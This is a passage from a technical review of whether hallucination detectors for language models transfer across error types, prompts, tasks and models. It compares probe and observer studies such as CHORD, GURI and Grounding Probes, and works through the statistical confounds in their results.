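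Although adding the other questions nearly tripled the size of the training set, the Aiersilan-style probe's AUROC on the new subjects fell from 0.677 to 0.598, with drops for athletes, musicians and buildings. Errors from ignorance may have taught the probe a pattern that doesn't apply to errors made despite knowledge. SAPLMA hardly changed, and the perturbation method lost less than one point, so any harm from mixing the two kinds of error depends on the detector.

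Even the full set does not test transfer directly, because the detectors' training data still included many errors made despite knowledge. A direct test would train the detectors only on questions for which the model lacked the facts, then apply them to the 849 questions about known candidates. The reverse test would need questions about athletes, musicians and buildings that the model had little knowledge of.

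The closest Tong and colleagues came to such a test was to move a detector from a dataset where most errors came from missing or false knowledge to one where most did not. They trained the perturbation method on TriviaQA and applied it unchanged to DROP, a set of questions about short passages that often require counting or arithmetic. In 85% of the TriviaQA errors they classified, the model lacked the relevant knowledge, meaning that it either had no clear preference for the right answer or clearly preferred the wrong one. By the corresponding test, it lacked the knowledge in only 33% of the DROP errors.

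| Model | TriviaQA, after training on TriviaQA | DROP, after training on TriviaQA | DROP, after training on DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.949 | 0.709 | 0.919 |
| Mistral | 0.964 | 0.852 | 0.968 |
| Qwen | 0.910 | 0.705 | 0.907 |

The detector still ranked errors above correct answers much better than chance, so some of what it learned carried over, but it did 12 to 21 points worse than one trained on DROP. The loss could come from the change in the kind of error, the change of task, or both. The knowledge tests also differed. For TriviaQA, Tong and colleagues compared the model's probabilities for the right and wrong answers without any accompanying text. For DROP, they checked whether the model could work out the answer from one or two relevant sentences. A model can pass the DROP test by reading and calculating, without having learned the answer in training.

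### Moving a probe between prompts

Evidence on transfer within HK+ errors is more direct. Simhi and colleagues trained one classifier on the Snowballing prompts and another on the Alice-Bob prompts, then tested both on the Alice-Bob prompts. At the 15th layer, the transferred classifier did about 5 percentage points worse on average than the one trained on Alice-Bob prompts, but still clearly better than chance.

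The results were similar when they tested the Snowballing classifier on the Persona and Truthful prompts. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues extended the work to prompts closer to ordinary use and again found that probes could generalise from one kind of prompt to another.

The drop from changing the prompt might have been slightly more than 5 points if both classifiers had trained on the same number of examples. Gemma made only 679 HK+ errors on TriviaQA with the milder Alice-Bob prompts. Training used 70% of them, so the Alice-Bob classifier had about 475 examples, while the Snowballing classifier had 700.

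The Alice-Bob prompts contain no series of false answers for the model to continue, so HK+ errors under the two prompts must share something else that distinguishes them from correct answers.

The features they share may not be specific to errors made despite knowledge. A probe would transfer between prompts just as well if it detected wrong answers of any kind, or types of question that the model often gets wrong. Some questions also produce errors under more than one prompt. If such a question appears in the training set with one prompt and in the test set with another, a probe can score better because it was trained on that question.

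Alternatively, the probe may detect weak knowledge. A question can count as known even if the model answers it correctly usually but not always. The model is probably more likely to get such questions wrong when the prompt changes, whatever the new prompt contains. In that case, HK+ errors would lie between firmly known answers and HK- errors, and a probe trained on them should detect HK- errors even better than HK+ errors.

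Testing the frozen HK+ probe on HK- errors would need no new data, because Simhi and colleagues had already used the hidden states of those errors to train their three-way classifier. If the probe scored well, its signal would be general, reflecting either falsehood or weak knowledge. If it scored near chance, the signal would be specific to errors the model makes despite knowing the answer.

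## Training a detector on another model's errors

Every detector in these tests learned from the errors of the model that it later judged. Labelled errors take work to collect, so a developer would like to reuse them for other models, or even reuse the finished detector. Researchers use the name "cross-model transfer" for at least three different experiments, with results that range from almost no loss to complete failure. The experiments differ in who wrote the answers and in whose hidden states the probe reads:

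| Experiment | Answers used in training | Answers used in testing | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on generic data | Correct answers and made-up wrong ones | The tested model's own | The tested model's throughout |
| Judging another model's text | The observer's own or other models' | Other models' | The observer's throughout |
| Moving a probe's weights | Model A's own | Model B's own | A's in training, B's in testing |

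The observer is the model whose hidden states the probe reads, and the generator is the model that wrote the answer.

### Made-up wrong answers

A generic dataset labels answers by whether they are true, regardless of what the tested model knows or would say. Simhi and colleagues built one from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, which already include correct answers. To get wrong answers, they prompted Mistral with each question and its correct answer and asked for an incorrect one. For example, Mistral replaced Jupiter with Saturn for a question about the planet with a great red spot.

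Simhi and colleagues then trained two linear classifiers for each of Llama, Gemma and Mistral, one on the generic data and the other on the tested model's own HK+ errors and correct answers. Both classifiers took the tested model's hidden states as input, and the researchers evaluated both on separating the same held-out HK+ errors from correct answers. To make the training sets more comparable, they put the Snowballing prompt, with its three false answers, before the questions in both sets.

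The generic classifier was less accurate for all three models, by varying amounts. This was true even for Mistral, which had written the made-up answers itself. But Mistral had written them on request after being given the correct answer, which is a different task from trying to answer the question and getting it wrong.

The gap may arise because the two kinds of wrong answer differ in probability. An HK+ error comes from greedy decoding, so each token was the model's most probable choice at that point. A made-up answer can be something the tested model would almost never say. A classifier trained on such answers could learn to detect improbable text, and would then miss errors that the model makes with high probability.

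The training sets also differ in the questions they contain. The generic data include questions that the tested model cannot answer, so some answers are labelled correct even though the model does not know they are correct. Each question in the generic data appears with both a right and a wrong answer, so the question itself gives no clue to the label. In the model-specific data, the model makes errors on some questions and not others, so part of that classifier's advantage may come from recognising error-prone types of question.

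Simhi and colleagues also report accuracy rather than AUROC, so a threshold that no longer fits could account for some of the gap.

The comparison therefore supports using model-specific data to detect HK+ errors, but generic and model-specific errors differ in both authorship and kind, so it does not show which difference matters. To test the effect of authorship alone, researchers could train a classifier for Llama on HK+ errors that Gemma wrote, with Llama processing the text. To test the effect of the kind of error alone, they could train another on Llama's own HK- errors.

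### How much the errors of different models overlap

Simhi and colleagues also argue for model-specific data on the grounds that different models fail on different questions. They used the WACK labels to compare which questions each pair of models knows, and found a Jaccard similarity of around 0.8 on TriviaQA and 0.6 on Natural Questions. For the questions that both models know, they compared which ones each model gets wrong under the Snowballing and Persona prompts. The similarity for these HK+ errors was only 0.1 to 0.36.

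If two models make equally many errors and the Jaccard similarity between their errors is J, each model shares 2J/(1 + J) of its errors with the other. That is 18% for a similarity of 0.1 and 53% for 0.36. In at least some of these settings, most of the labels for questions Llama gets wrong despite knowing the answer would therefore be incorrect for Gemma.

Low values are partly a result of low error rates. If two models each failed on 5% of the questions they both know, and did so independently, the similarity would be

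(0.05 × 0.05) / (0.05 + 0.05 − 0.05 × 0.05) ≈ 0.03

If the models made errors independently at the rates Simhi and colleagues report, the expected values would be about 0.02 to 0.07 for the Persona prompts and 0.07 to 0.13 for Snowballing. The observed values are mostly higher, so some questions are hard for more than one model.

Each model knows the answers to about two thirds of the questions in TriviaQA and one third of those in Natural Questions. If what one model knows were independent of what another knows, the similarity between their knowledge would be 0.5 on TriviaQA and 0.2 on Natural Questions. The observed values are 0.8 and 0.6. The models have learned much the same facts but differ in when they fail to produce them.

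However, a small overlap between models' errors does not show that a detector must be trained on errors from its own model. Different prompts to the same model also produce mostly different HK+ errors, yet a probe trained on one prompt lost little accuracy on another. Two sets of errors can involve different questions and still shift the hidden states in the same direction.

### Detecting an error before the model answers

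Model-specific data have a clearer advantage when a detector has to predict an error before the model answers, because a probe at the last token of the question cannot be trained on a generic dataset.

Simhi and colleagues compared three classifiers on this task, using Mistral with the Snowballing prompts:

| Training data | Token read in training | Result at the last token of the question |
|---|---|---|
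| Model-specific | Last token of the question | Predicted HK+ errors well |
| Model-specific | Last token of the answer | 60–70% accuracy in some layers on TriviaQA, low on Natural Questions |
| Generic | Last token of the answer | At or below chance |

Results for Llama and Gemma were similar. The classifiers in the top and bottom rows differ in both training data and token position, so comparing them doesn't show that generic data lack a useful signal. One was trained at the token where it was tested, while the other was trained at the end of the answer and tested at the end of the question. The middle row shows that this mismatch lowers performance a lot even with model-specific data.

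Two of the classifiers were trained at the end of the answer, so comparing them removes the difference in position. On TriviaQA, the one trained on model-specific data still did better. On Natural Questions, neither worked well, so the change of position may account for most of the failure there.

When a test set has equal numbers of errors and correct answers, a detector scores below 50% only if it flags correct answers more often than errors. A badly placed threshold alone cannot cause this, because a detector that gives every example the same label scores exactly 50%. But with 300 test examples of each kind, random variation has a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points, so a score slightly below 50% may be due to chance.

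The classifier that did well must have used something about how the model processes the question, such as a sign of weak knowledge. The model had not yet made a false statement for it to detect, and it cannot have relied on the misleading prompt, which also came before the questions the model answered correctly.

### Letting one model judge another model's text

In the observer experiments, the observer processes the question and the generator's answer, and the probe takes the observer's hidden states as input. The detector needs only the generator's text, so the method works even for commercial models whose activations are not public.

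In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) collected long, detailed answers from five models: two Llama models (8B and 70B), Gemma-2-9B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-Small (24B). Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and labelled the names, dates, citations and other details in each answer as supported or unsupported. The labels contain errors. A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50, and in a separate test Claude found 81% of the errors inserted into the text and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

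Obeso and colleagues trained a detector for each model on that model's own answers. Each detector combines a linear probe near the top of the network with small trainable matrices that adjust the layers below it. The researchers then tested each detector on the other models' answers. Its AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on its own model's answers. In the main tests, detectors of this type reached an AUROC of about 0.87 to 0.90 on their own model's long answers.

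A detector for Mistral-Small performed about as well when trained on the smaller Llama's answers as when trained on Mistral-Small's own, with differences of at most 0.02. The small matrices change the observer's computation, so these results do not show that a linear probe on unchanged hidden states would transfer equally well.

*Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (Mrykhin and Malykh, 2026) instead tested short answers to TriviaQA questions. The method kept the observer's weights fixed and added a few trainable vectors to its input, as if they were extra tokens. A linear probe then read a single hidden state. With five added vectors and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the method trains 24,577 numbers (20,480 in the vectors and 4,097 in the probe), a tiny fraction of the billions in the model.

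Mrykhin and Malykh used Qwen3 models with 0.6, 8 and 32 billion parameters and a Gemma 3 model with 12 billion. For each model, they trained a detector on that model's answers and then tested it on the other models' answers too. Each detector generally did best on its own model's answers, so something specific to the model that wrote the answer helps. But for any given model's answers, the best detector was typically the one built on Qwen3-32B, the largest model. Mrykhin and Malykh conclude that the size of the model a detector is built on matters more than whether that model wrote the answer.

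Obeso and colleagues also found that larger observers did better, whichever model had written the text. In both studies, the detectors for larger observers also have more trainable parameters, which could explain part of the effect. Another possible explanation is that larger models know more. An observer that has learned that Bryan Robson was Manchester United's longest-serving captain has a basis for rejecting the answer "Roy Keane". Without that knowledge, it can only judge whether the answer sounds plausible.

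### Observers that have the facts in front of them

*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) tested whether a response is supported by passages supplied with the question. A statement counts as supported if it appears in those passages and unsupported if it doesn't, regardless of whether it is true. This makes the study a useful comparison, because the task is faithfulness to a text rather than factual accuracy, and its observers do not need to know the facts.

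Rathmayr and colleagues give the observer the passages, the question and the finished response, then average the observer's hidden states over all response tokens at a middle layer. They project these averages onto the 512 directions along which they vary most and train a linear classifier on the result. The training data are 15,090 responses from RAGTruth, a dataset in which human annotators marked unsupported text in the output of six generators, including GPT-4 and several Llama 2 models.

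On 2,700 test responses, the AUROC was 0.879 with a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 observer and 0.894 with a 14-billion-parameter one. This small gain fits the idea that size helps on TriviaQA because larger models know more of the answers, although the probes and models differ too.

The observers' hidden states also held more information than their direct answers. Rathmayr and colleagues asked the observers whether any part of the response was unsupported and used the probability of "yes" as a score, which gave AUROCs between 0.418 and 0.728. They tried only one prompt, so a better one might narrow the gap.

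All six generators appeared in the training data, so the test scores alone are weak evidence of how well the probe would work on a new one. To test this, Rathmayr and colleagues removed one generator at a time and retrained the probe on the same number of examples. The AUROC for individual generators changed by between −0.012 and +0.027, where a positive value means the probe did better without having seen that generator.

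In this test, all six generators had responded to the same passages and questions, so the probe could still learn from those passages through the other five generators' responses. When Rathmayr and colleagues kept the test passages out of training as well, the average change was −0.003, with an interval of −0.018 to +0.013 across generators. They conclude that leaving out a generator lowers performance by at most about 0.02.

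Pooling responses from different generators also raises the score. Unsupported content appears in 9% of GPT-4's responses and 56% of Mistral-7B's. A probe could therefore rank many responses correctly from the generator's style alone. With the 14-billion-parameter observer, the AUROC was 0.894 on the pooled responses but averaged 0.857 when each generator was tested separately.

### Whose knowledge counts

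The main results of these three studies do not separate HK+ from HK- errors. The distinction barely applies to *Grounding Probes*, since the response has to agree with a text rather than the facts. In the other two studies, the distinction is more complicated because the generator and the observer can each know or not know the answer.

Suppose a generator outputs the claim that John F. Kennedy became chancellor of a united Germany in 1990. An observer that has learned that Helmut Kohl held the office could detect a mismatch whether the generator made the error despite knowledge or from ignorance. The detector therefore depends on the observer's knowledge. The generator's knowledge matters only because models tend to learn the same facts.

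The overlap figures from Simhi and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much the observer's knowledge differs from the generator's. If each model knows the answers to two thirds of the TriviaQA questions, and the Jaccard similarity between the two sets is 0.8, the observer knows about 89% of the answers that the generator knows and 22% of those that it does not. For Natural Questions, with one third known and a similarity of 0.6, the figures are 75% and about 13%.

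On these numbers, an observer of similar size would know the answer for most of the generator's HK+ errors and few of its HK- errors. If detection depended mainly on the observer's knowledge, HK+ errors would therefore be easier to catch. A probe that reads the generator's own states and relies on signs of unfamiliarity should instead do better on HK- errors. A much larger observer would narrow the gap, because it would also know many answers that the generator doesn't.

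The estimate is rough because models probably know the answers to HK+ questions less firmly than those to other questions they can answer, and because an observer can use clues that require no knowledge of the answer, such as an unfamiliar name. But it suggests a simple experiment in which a model that makes an HK+ error rereads its answer without the misleading prompt. The model could serve as its own observer because it knows the right answer. Simhi and colleagues trained their probes on hidden states produced with that prompt still in place.

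### Moving a probe's weights to another model

An observer takes extra computation because it has to process every answer it evaluates. A developer could avoid this by applying the weights of a trained probe directly to the hidden states of a new generator. Rathmayr and colleagues did not test this, but expect it to fail because the hidden states of two models are not aligned.

A case with two dimensions shows the problem. Suppose that errors shift the hidden states by (1, 0) in model A and by (0, 1) in model B. A probe trained on A learns the weights w = (1, 0), which use only the first entry. Applied to the shift in B, it gives

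w·(0, 1) = 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0

The original probe gives errors and correct answers the same average score in B, and if the states vary in the same way around both averages, its AUROC is 0.5. The states in B still distinguish errors from correct answers, since a probe with weights (0, 1) would work as well there as the original did in A.

Nothing in training prevents such a mismatch. Swapping two entries throughout a model's hidden states and rearranging its weights to match would not change the text it produces. An entry's position therefore has no fixed meaning, and there is no reason to expect models that start from different random weights to use the same entries for the same purpose.

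With thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are almost always close to perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of the angle between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 1/√4,096 = 1/64. By the formula from the earlier simplified model, a probe with an AUROC of 0.93 on its own language model would then typically have an AUROC between 0.49 and 0.51 on the other.

*CHORD* (Deng, Fang et al., 2026) reports similar results. Its pilot study trained three published detectors, including SAPLMA, on Llama 3.1, Qwen3 or Ministral 3, all at the 8-billion-parameter scale. These models' hidden states have the same length, so a detector trained on one model can be used on the others without conversion. The examples came from seven benchmarks covering factual questions, mathematics, programming and the use of software tools. All three detectors worked well on the model they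 were trained on but performed close to chance on the other two.

Each model in this study wrote its own answers, so both the writer and the hidden states changed. The observer experiments suggest that changing the writer lowers AUROC by only a few hundredths. Most of the loss must then come from the change in hidden states.

A larger test gave the same result. Deng and colleagues used eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Ministral families, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. They trained each detector on two families and tested it on the third, after spreading shorter hidden states over a common length. Four published methods had average AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.52. On a new benchmark but the same model, these methods reached 0.64 to 0.68, so they can learn a useful signal when training and testing use the same model's hidden states.

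Deng and colleagues also compared which examples lie close together in each model. For each of 5,000 examples, they found the ten nearest neighbours in each model's hidden states and measured the fraction that were the same. The overlap was 0.03 to 0.11, compared with about 0.002 expected by chance. If the hidden states differed only in the order or orientation of their entries, the overlap would be 1. The models therefore share some structure, but their hidden states differ in more than order and orientation.

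### Using relations instead of coordinates

Deng and colleagues propose a detector, CHORD, that tries to use this common structure. It relies on distances between points, which can stay the same when the coordinates change. For example, the points (1, 0) and (3, 0) are 2 apart, and swapping the entries of each gives (0, 1) and (0, 3), which are also 2 apart.

The detector takes hidden states from several layers and tokens, cuts each one into blocks, and treats each block as a node in a network. For each pair of nodes, it computes how far apart they are in the model and how similar their contents are. An attention mechanism uses these distances and similarities to update the nodes, and a small classifier combines the updated nodes into one score.

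The training procedure also prepares the detector for new models. At each step, it holds out one of the training models, updates the detector on the others and favours updates that improve results on the held-out model. The detector therefore gains little from patterns that work in only one model.

CHORD reached an average AUROC of 0.804 on the held-out families and beat every other method for all eight models on all seven benchmarks. The best alternative, InterrogateLLM, needs no training on labelled errors and averaged 0.715. CHORD's score fell to 0.708 without the attention mechanism that uses relations, and to 0.727 with ordinary training. CHORD therefore needs both this mechanism and its own training method for a clear advantage over methods that require no training.

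It is less clear that the distances explain the success. Before building CHORD, Deng and colleagues tested simpler features with fixed formulas, which averaged the tokens' hidden states using the distances between tokens as weights. A detector using these averages reached 0.62 to 0.67 on a new model, compared with 0.47 to 0.52 for one using raw hidden states. But an average of hidden states is still in each model's own coordinates, so the swap in the two-dimensional example would affect it as much as a raw state. Something besides the invariance of distances must therefore be helping.

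CHORD learns from several models in order to work on a new one, whereas the pilot study took a detector trained on one model and applied it to another. CHORD's success therefore does not show that an existing linear probe can be reused on a different model. Deng and colleagues also do not separate errors by what the model knew, so it is unclear whether the gain applies to HK+ errors.

### Detectors based on tokens

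Another way to avoid the problem is to use only the model's output probabilities instead of its hidden states. Two models may store "Paris" in different ways, but a 60% probability for the word "Paris" has the same format in both.

*Gray-Box Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Token Identities* (Goldshtein, Grunbaum and colleagues, 2026) introduces a detector of this kind, called GURI. At every step of an answer, GURI receives the ten most probable tokens and their probabilities. It represents each token by a fixed random vector, which is the same for every model. It can therefore distinguish a model whose most probable tokens are "big" and "small" from one whose most probable tokens are "big" and "huge", even if the probabilities are identical.

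GURI was trained on one model's answers and applied unchanged to another's. Tests with Gemma-4-12B, Llama-3.2-3B and Ministral-3-8B on three question-answering datasets gave 18 transfers between different models. In 17 of them, GURI beat a simple confidence score computed from the new model's probabilities. In five, it also beat LOS-Net, an earlier detector that uses only probabilities, even though LOS-Net had been trained on the new model.

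A shared format is not enough, though. LOS-Net's input also has the same format for every model, but after transfer it beat the confidence score in only 7 of the 18 cases. One reason could be that models differ in how their probabilities relate to accuracy. An answer with a probability of 60% may usually be correct in one model and wrong in another. The identity of the competing tokens seems to provide information that varies less between models.

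The labels in this experiment are somewhat unreliable because the three models kept writing until they reached 100 tokens, even after finishing their answers, and a reply counted as correct if the reference answer appeared anywhere in that text. Goldshtein and colleagues also do not divide errors by what the model knew. Confident errors may remain difficult to detect, because the answer's probability detected AHs no better than chance. GURI could improve on this only if the alternatives to a confident false answer differ from the alternatives to a true one.

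### Where the results conflict

The near-chance scores in *CHORD* and the small losses that Obeso and colleagues report can both be correct. A probe can work on text from a new generator if it still reads the same observer model, yet fail when someone applies its weights to a different model. People often confuse these two kinds of transfer when they argue about whether a detector has found a general sign of falsehood. Success on other models' text shows that the errors share something the observer can detect, but not that all models represent it in the same direction.

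Simhi and colleagues found that detectors trained on made-up answers always did worse than those trained on the tested model's own errors, but Obeso and colleagues found almost no loss when another model supplied the training answers. Another model wrote the answers in both cases, but the Llama answers that Obeso and colleagues used contain mistakes made while trying to answer, whereas Mistral wrote the made-up answers to be wrong. The made-up answers may therefore have been worse training data because their errors were artificial, rather than because another model wrote them.

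Simhi and colleagues tested only HK+ errors, while Obeso and colleagues tested all unsupported details together. If most of those details were guesses about obscure facts, a detector could score well overall by recognising guesses, even if it did worse on HK+ errors. The overall score would then provide little evidence about transfer to HK+ errors.

The effect of the generator's size is also unsettled. Obeso and colleagues found that every observer did better on text from smaller models, and suggested that larger models state correct facts that the observer cannot verify. Mrykhin and Malykh found that detectors generally did best on their own model's answers, which for Qwen3-32B's detector came from the largest generator. The two patterns may reflect different tasks, since long answers contain many obscure details and short trivia answers contain only one fact.

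The conflict over training data would be easier to resolve. Researchers could train a probe on Llama's internal states as it processes ordinary mistakes by Gemma, then test the probe separately on Llama's errors made despite knowledge (HK+) and from ignorance (HK-). If it performed as well on both as a probe trained on Llama's own errors, developers could share labelled errors between models. If it performed as well only on HK- errors, they would still need to collect HK+ errors for each model.

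## Other reasons a detector can fail to transfer

If a probe trained on HK- errors (made from ignorance) scored much worse on HK+ errors (made despite knowledge) in the missing test, the two kinds of error might differ inside the model. But the HK+ errors might also concern more famous people, follow different prompts or come in shorter answers, and any of these differences could lower the score. Several studies that did not sort errors by what the model knew found that detectors can fail when the subject, the task or the source of the answers changes.

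### New subjects and new tasks

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested detectors on six datasets covering trivia, law, finance, science, moral judgement and computer code. Each detector is a linear classifier that picks a small set of neurons, the individual units of a model's MLPs, to predict wrong answers. Its inputs are the neurons' activations, each multiplied by the length of that neuron's output weight vector. Across five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, the mean AUROC was 0.783 on held-out questions from the training dataset and 0.563 on the other datasets.

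The datasets differed in task as well as subject. The trivia dataset has open questions, the finance dataset has sentences to classify as positive or negative, and the code dataset has functions to check for security flaws. Transfer worked best between law and science, with AUROCs of 0.698 and 0.722. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both subjects require structured logical reasoning, but both datasets are multiple-choice tests, so the shared format could explain the result just as well.

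Some scores were far below chance. For one model, a detector trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on moral judgement. A bias in the model's answers could cause this. If a model says "yes" too often in one task, most of its errors there are "yes" answers, and a detector can find them by detecting "yes". In a task where the model says "no" too often, the same detector would mostly flag correct answers. Scores can also vary by chance, because some test sets had as few as 26 examples. With 13 errors and 13 correct answers, a detector that assigns scores at random would have an AUROC between about 0.27 and 0.73 in 95% of tests. The averages are therefore more reliable than the scores for single pairs of datasets.

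Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different subjects involve different "hallucination neurons". However, the selected neurons also changed when they retrained a classifier on the same subject with another random seed, with an average Jaccard similarity of only 0.467 between selections. Switching off the selected neurons changed the rate of wrong answers by about 0.2 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The neurons predict errors but have little influence on them, as one would expect if they partly reflect the type of question.

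Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained linear probes on ten datasets and tested each probe on the others. For the chat version of Mistral-7B, most scores were above 0.5, but no score could fall below 0.5 because they recorded the AUROC or one minus the AUROC, whichever was larger. On datasets they weren't trained on, the probes rarely did better than a simple measure of confidence, the lowest logit among the answer's tokens. A logit is the raw score that the model converts into a token's probability.

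The exceptions were mostly datasets that require similar skills. Probes transferred among three sets of factual questions and among several tests of common-sense reasoning. A change of task can explain poor transfer between HK- errors from trivia and HK+ errors from mathematics, but not between HK- and HK+ errors from the same trivia dataset.

Errors differ even within a single task. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question and trained probes to recognise several patterns in those answers. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that produced more than ten different answers, but 0.59 to 0.67 for questions on which the model gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. These patterns describe how consistent the answers are, and a model can repeat a wrong answer whether or not it also knows the right one.

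### When the task predicts the error

A detector can also perform worse on new data because its original score was misleading. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk et al., 2025) examined detectors on RAGTruth, which contains answers to questions, summaries, and descriptions of JSON data. In the test set for Llama-2 7B, 82% of the data descriptions contained unsupported text, compared with 35% of the answers and 34% of the summaries.

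They tried a rule that flags every data description and nothing else. It catches 54% of the responses with unsupported text and correctly passes 88% of the others. For a rule with only two possible scores, the AUROC is the average of these two rates:

(0.54 + 0.88) / 2 = 0.71

ReDeEP, one of the leading detectors, had an AUROC of 0.73 across all tasks combined. Within each task, where a rule based on task type would be useless, its AUROC was 0.40 on data descriptions, 0.64 on answers and 0.58 on summaries. A linear probe on the model's activations detected whether the prompt contained JSON with an AUROC of 1.0, so a detector that uses activations could easily learn to rely on task type.

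The shortcut disappears in SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages. The AUROC of a linear probe trained on RAGTruth fell from 0.80 to 0.51 there, and SAPLMA's fell from 0.75 to 0.55. Part of this loss comes from the missing shortcut rather than from a different kind of hallucination. Dubanowska and colleagues also trained the linear probe on a single RAGTruth task, using the layer that had worked best on all three tasks together. It scored only 0.56 to 0.60 on that same task, so it had little useful signal to transfer.

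Pooling subjects can also make a detector look worse than it is. Yeats, Buckheit and colleagues (2025), in *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?*, tested three scores that summarise how spread out a response's hidden states are or how much its tokens attend to themselves. They used Llama-3.1-8B and answers from a template, such as a correct or incorrect product of two numbers. For the largest errors, the best score had an AUROC of 0.92 on multiplication, 0.75 on historical dates and 0.65 on counting words. When the three subjects were pooled, no score had an AUROC above 0.60. The typical score differed more between subjects than between right and wrong answers, so pooling hid the difference between right and wrong answers.

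To correct for this, they compared each answer with altered versions of itself. They changed the number by 1, 2 or 5 in either direction and computed

z = (f − μ) / σ

where f is the score of the original answer, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of the six altered versions. On the smallest errors, with all subjects pooled, AUROCs rose from between 0.55 and 0.56 to between 0.89 and 0.96. The comparison works because the question and the wording stay the same and only the number changes. It is also easier than most real cases. If an answer is wrong by 1, one of its altered versions is the correct answer, whereas a wrong name has no obvious list of neighbours that includes the right one.

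### Planted correlations

In natural data, researchers can't easily tell which associations a model has learned. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, therefore planted some. They invented 20,000 people with six attributes each, such as a birth city, a university and an employer, and linked surnames to particular values. With probability ρ, a person's attribute takes the value linked to the surname. Otherwise, it takes a random value from the full list. If the list has m values, the surname predicts the attribute correctly with probability

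ρ + (1 − ρ) / m

With ρ = 0.9 and 100 possible cities, that is 90.1%. With ρ = 0, it is 1%, so the surname is useless.

Wang and colleagues trained small models resembling GPT-2 on descriptions of half of these people and held out the other half. They tested a linear probe and several detectors based on probabilities or attention. Some detectors worked well at ρ = 0, but most did poorly at ρ = 0.9. The same happened when the researchers taught the invented facts to SmolLM2, an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters.

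If an invented person never appeared in a model's training data, any birthplace the model makes up for them comes from ignorance, whatever the value of ρ. But a strong correlation lets the model guess with confidence, much as it would state a fact it has learned. A detector trained on hesitant guesses could therefore fail on confident ones, even though both come from ignorance. If the HK+ errors in a test are more confident than the HK- errors, a researcher could mistake the effect of confidence for the effect of knowledge.

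They also trained models to answer "I don't know" to questions about unknown people. The unknown people in the test had the same distribution of names as the known ones, so the models could not recognise them by an unusual name. As ρ rose, the models refused fewer questions about unknown people and correctly answered fewer questions about known people. Models with 1 billion parameters had the same problem as those with 100 million.

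For real facts, Wang and colleagues tested open models with about 20 and 30 billion parameters on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. They measured how often the entities in a question and in the model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. As this overlap increased, every detector became less accurate, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the most overlap. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from planted correlations, because questions with more overlap may also differ in popularity, subject or difficulty.

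### What hidden states add to the output

A probe may also rely on information available from the text or its probabilities. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much hidden states add to such information. They built a detector from the prompt, the response, its length and format, the model's probabilities and its agreement across repeated samples. They then added the score of a probe on the hidden states and calculated the difference in AUROC.

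The experiments used two cybersecurity tasks. In one, the model reads a description of an attack technique or software weakness and writes its official identifier. A response counts as wrong if it contains an identifier that does not exist. The other task is a multiple-choice test.

| Model and task | Output features | Hidden states alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, identifiers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
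| Llama-3.1-8B, identifiers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 |

On identifiers, the probe looks strong on its own but adds at most 0.004. A classifier that saw only the identifiers in Qwen's responses reached 0.983. The same identifier could appear in both the training and test sets, so a classifier could learn which identifiers the model tends to invent, which wouldn't help it on trivia questions.

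On multiple choice, the hidden states added 0.029 for Qwen and 0.060 for Llama. Llama often explained its choice, and when Li and colleagues also gave the output-based detector this explanation, Llama's gain fell to 0.039. The hidden states therefore contain some information that the other inputs lack, but the measured amount depends on how good the output-based detector is.

The same measurement would help test transfer between HK+ and HK- errors. If a probe mostly repeats the model's output probabilities, it may fail on HK+ errors only because the model is more confident in them. Comparing a good output-based detector with and without the probe, on each kind of error, would show whether the hidden states contribute anything that transfers.

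### Pairs of right and wrong answers

Much higher scores come from datasets that pair each question with right and wrong answers. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, used three such datasets and three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. A linear probe reached an average AUROC of 0.952. They then calculated the vector δ from the average correct state to the average wrong one and removed this direction from every hidden state:

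h′ = h − (h·δ / ‖δ‖²) δ

After that, the AUROC was 0.499. They conclude that a single shift between the two averages dominates the signal.

In these pairs, as with Simhi and colleagues' made-up answers, the question gives no clue to the label, so a probe can't benefit from recognising obscure subjects or difficult questions. Answer length is also a weak clue. A detector that used only length scored between 0.51 and 0.61, and removing the effect of length changed the probe's AUROC by at most 0.003. But the right and wrong answers can still differ in style, plausibility and author.

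The drop to chance is also weaker evidence for a single signal than it seems. Removing δ makes the average wrong state equal to the average correct state in the training data. Every linear score then has the same average in both groups, so logistic regression, the classifier used here, can do no better than give every example the same score. This would happen no matter how many separate signals the data contained.

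A made-up example shows why. Suppose correct answers lie around (0, 0), HK+ errors around (1, 0) and HK- errors around (0, 1). With equal numbers of both kinds, the average error is at δ = (½, ½). Removing this direction moves the HK+ errors to (½, −½) and the HK- errors to (−½, ½). Their average is now (0, 0), the same as for correct answers, so a linear classifier trained on both kinds together learns nothing. Each kind still differs from correct answers, so a probe trained on one kind alone would detect that kind, but it would score the other kind as less likely to be errors than correct answers are.

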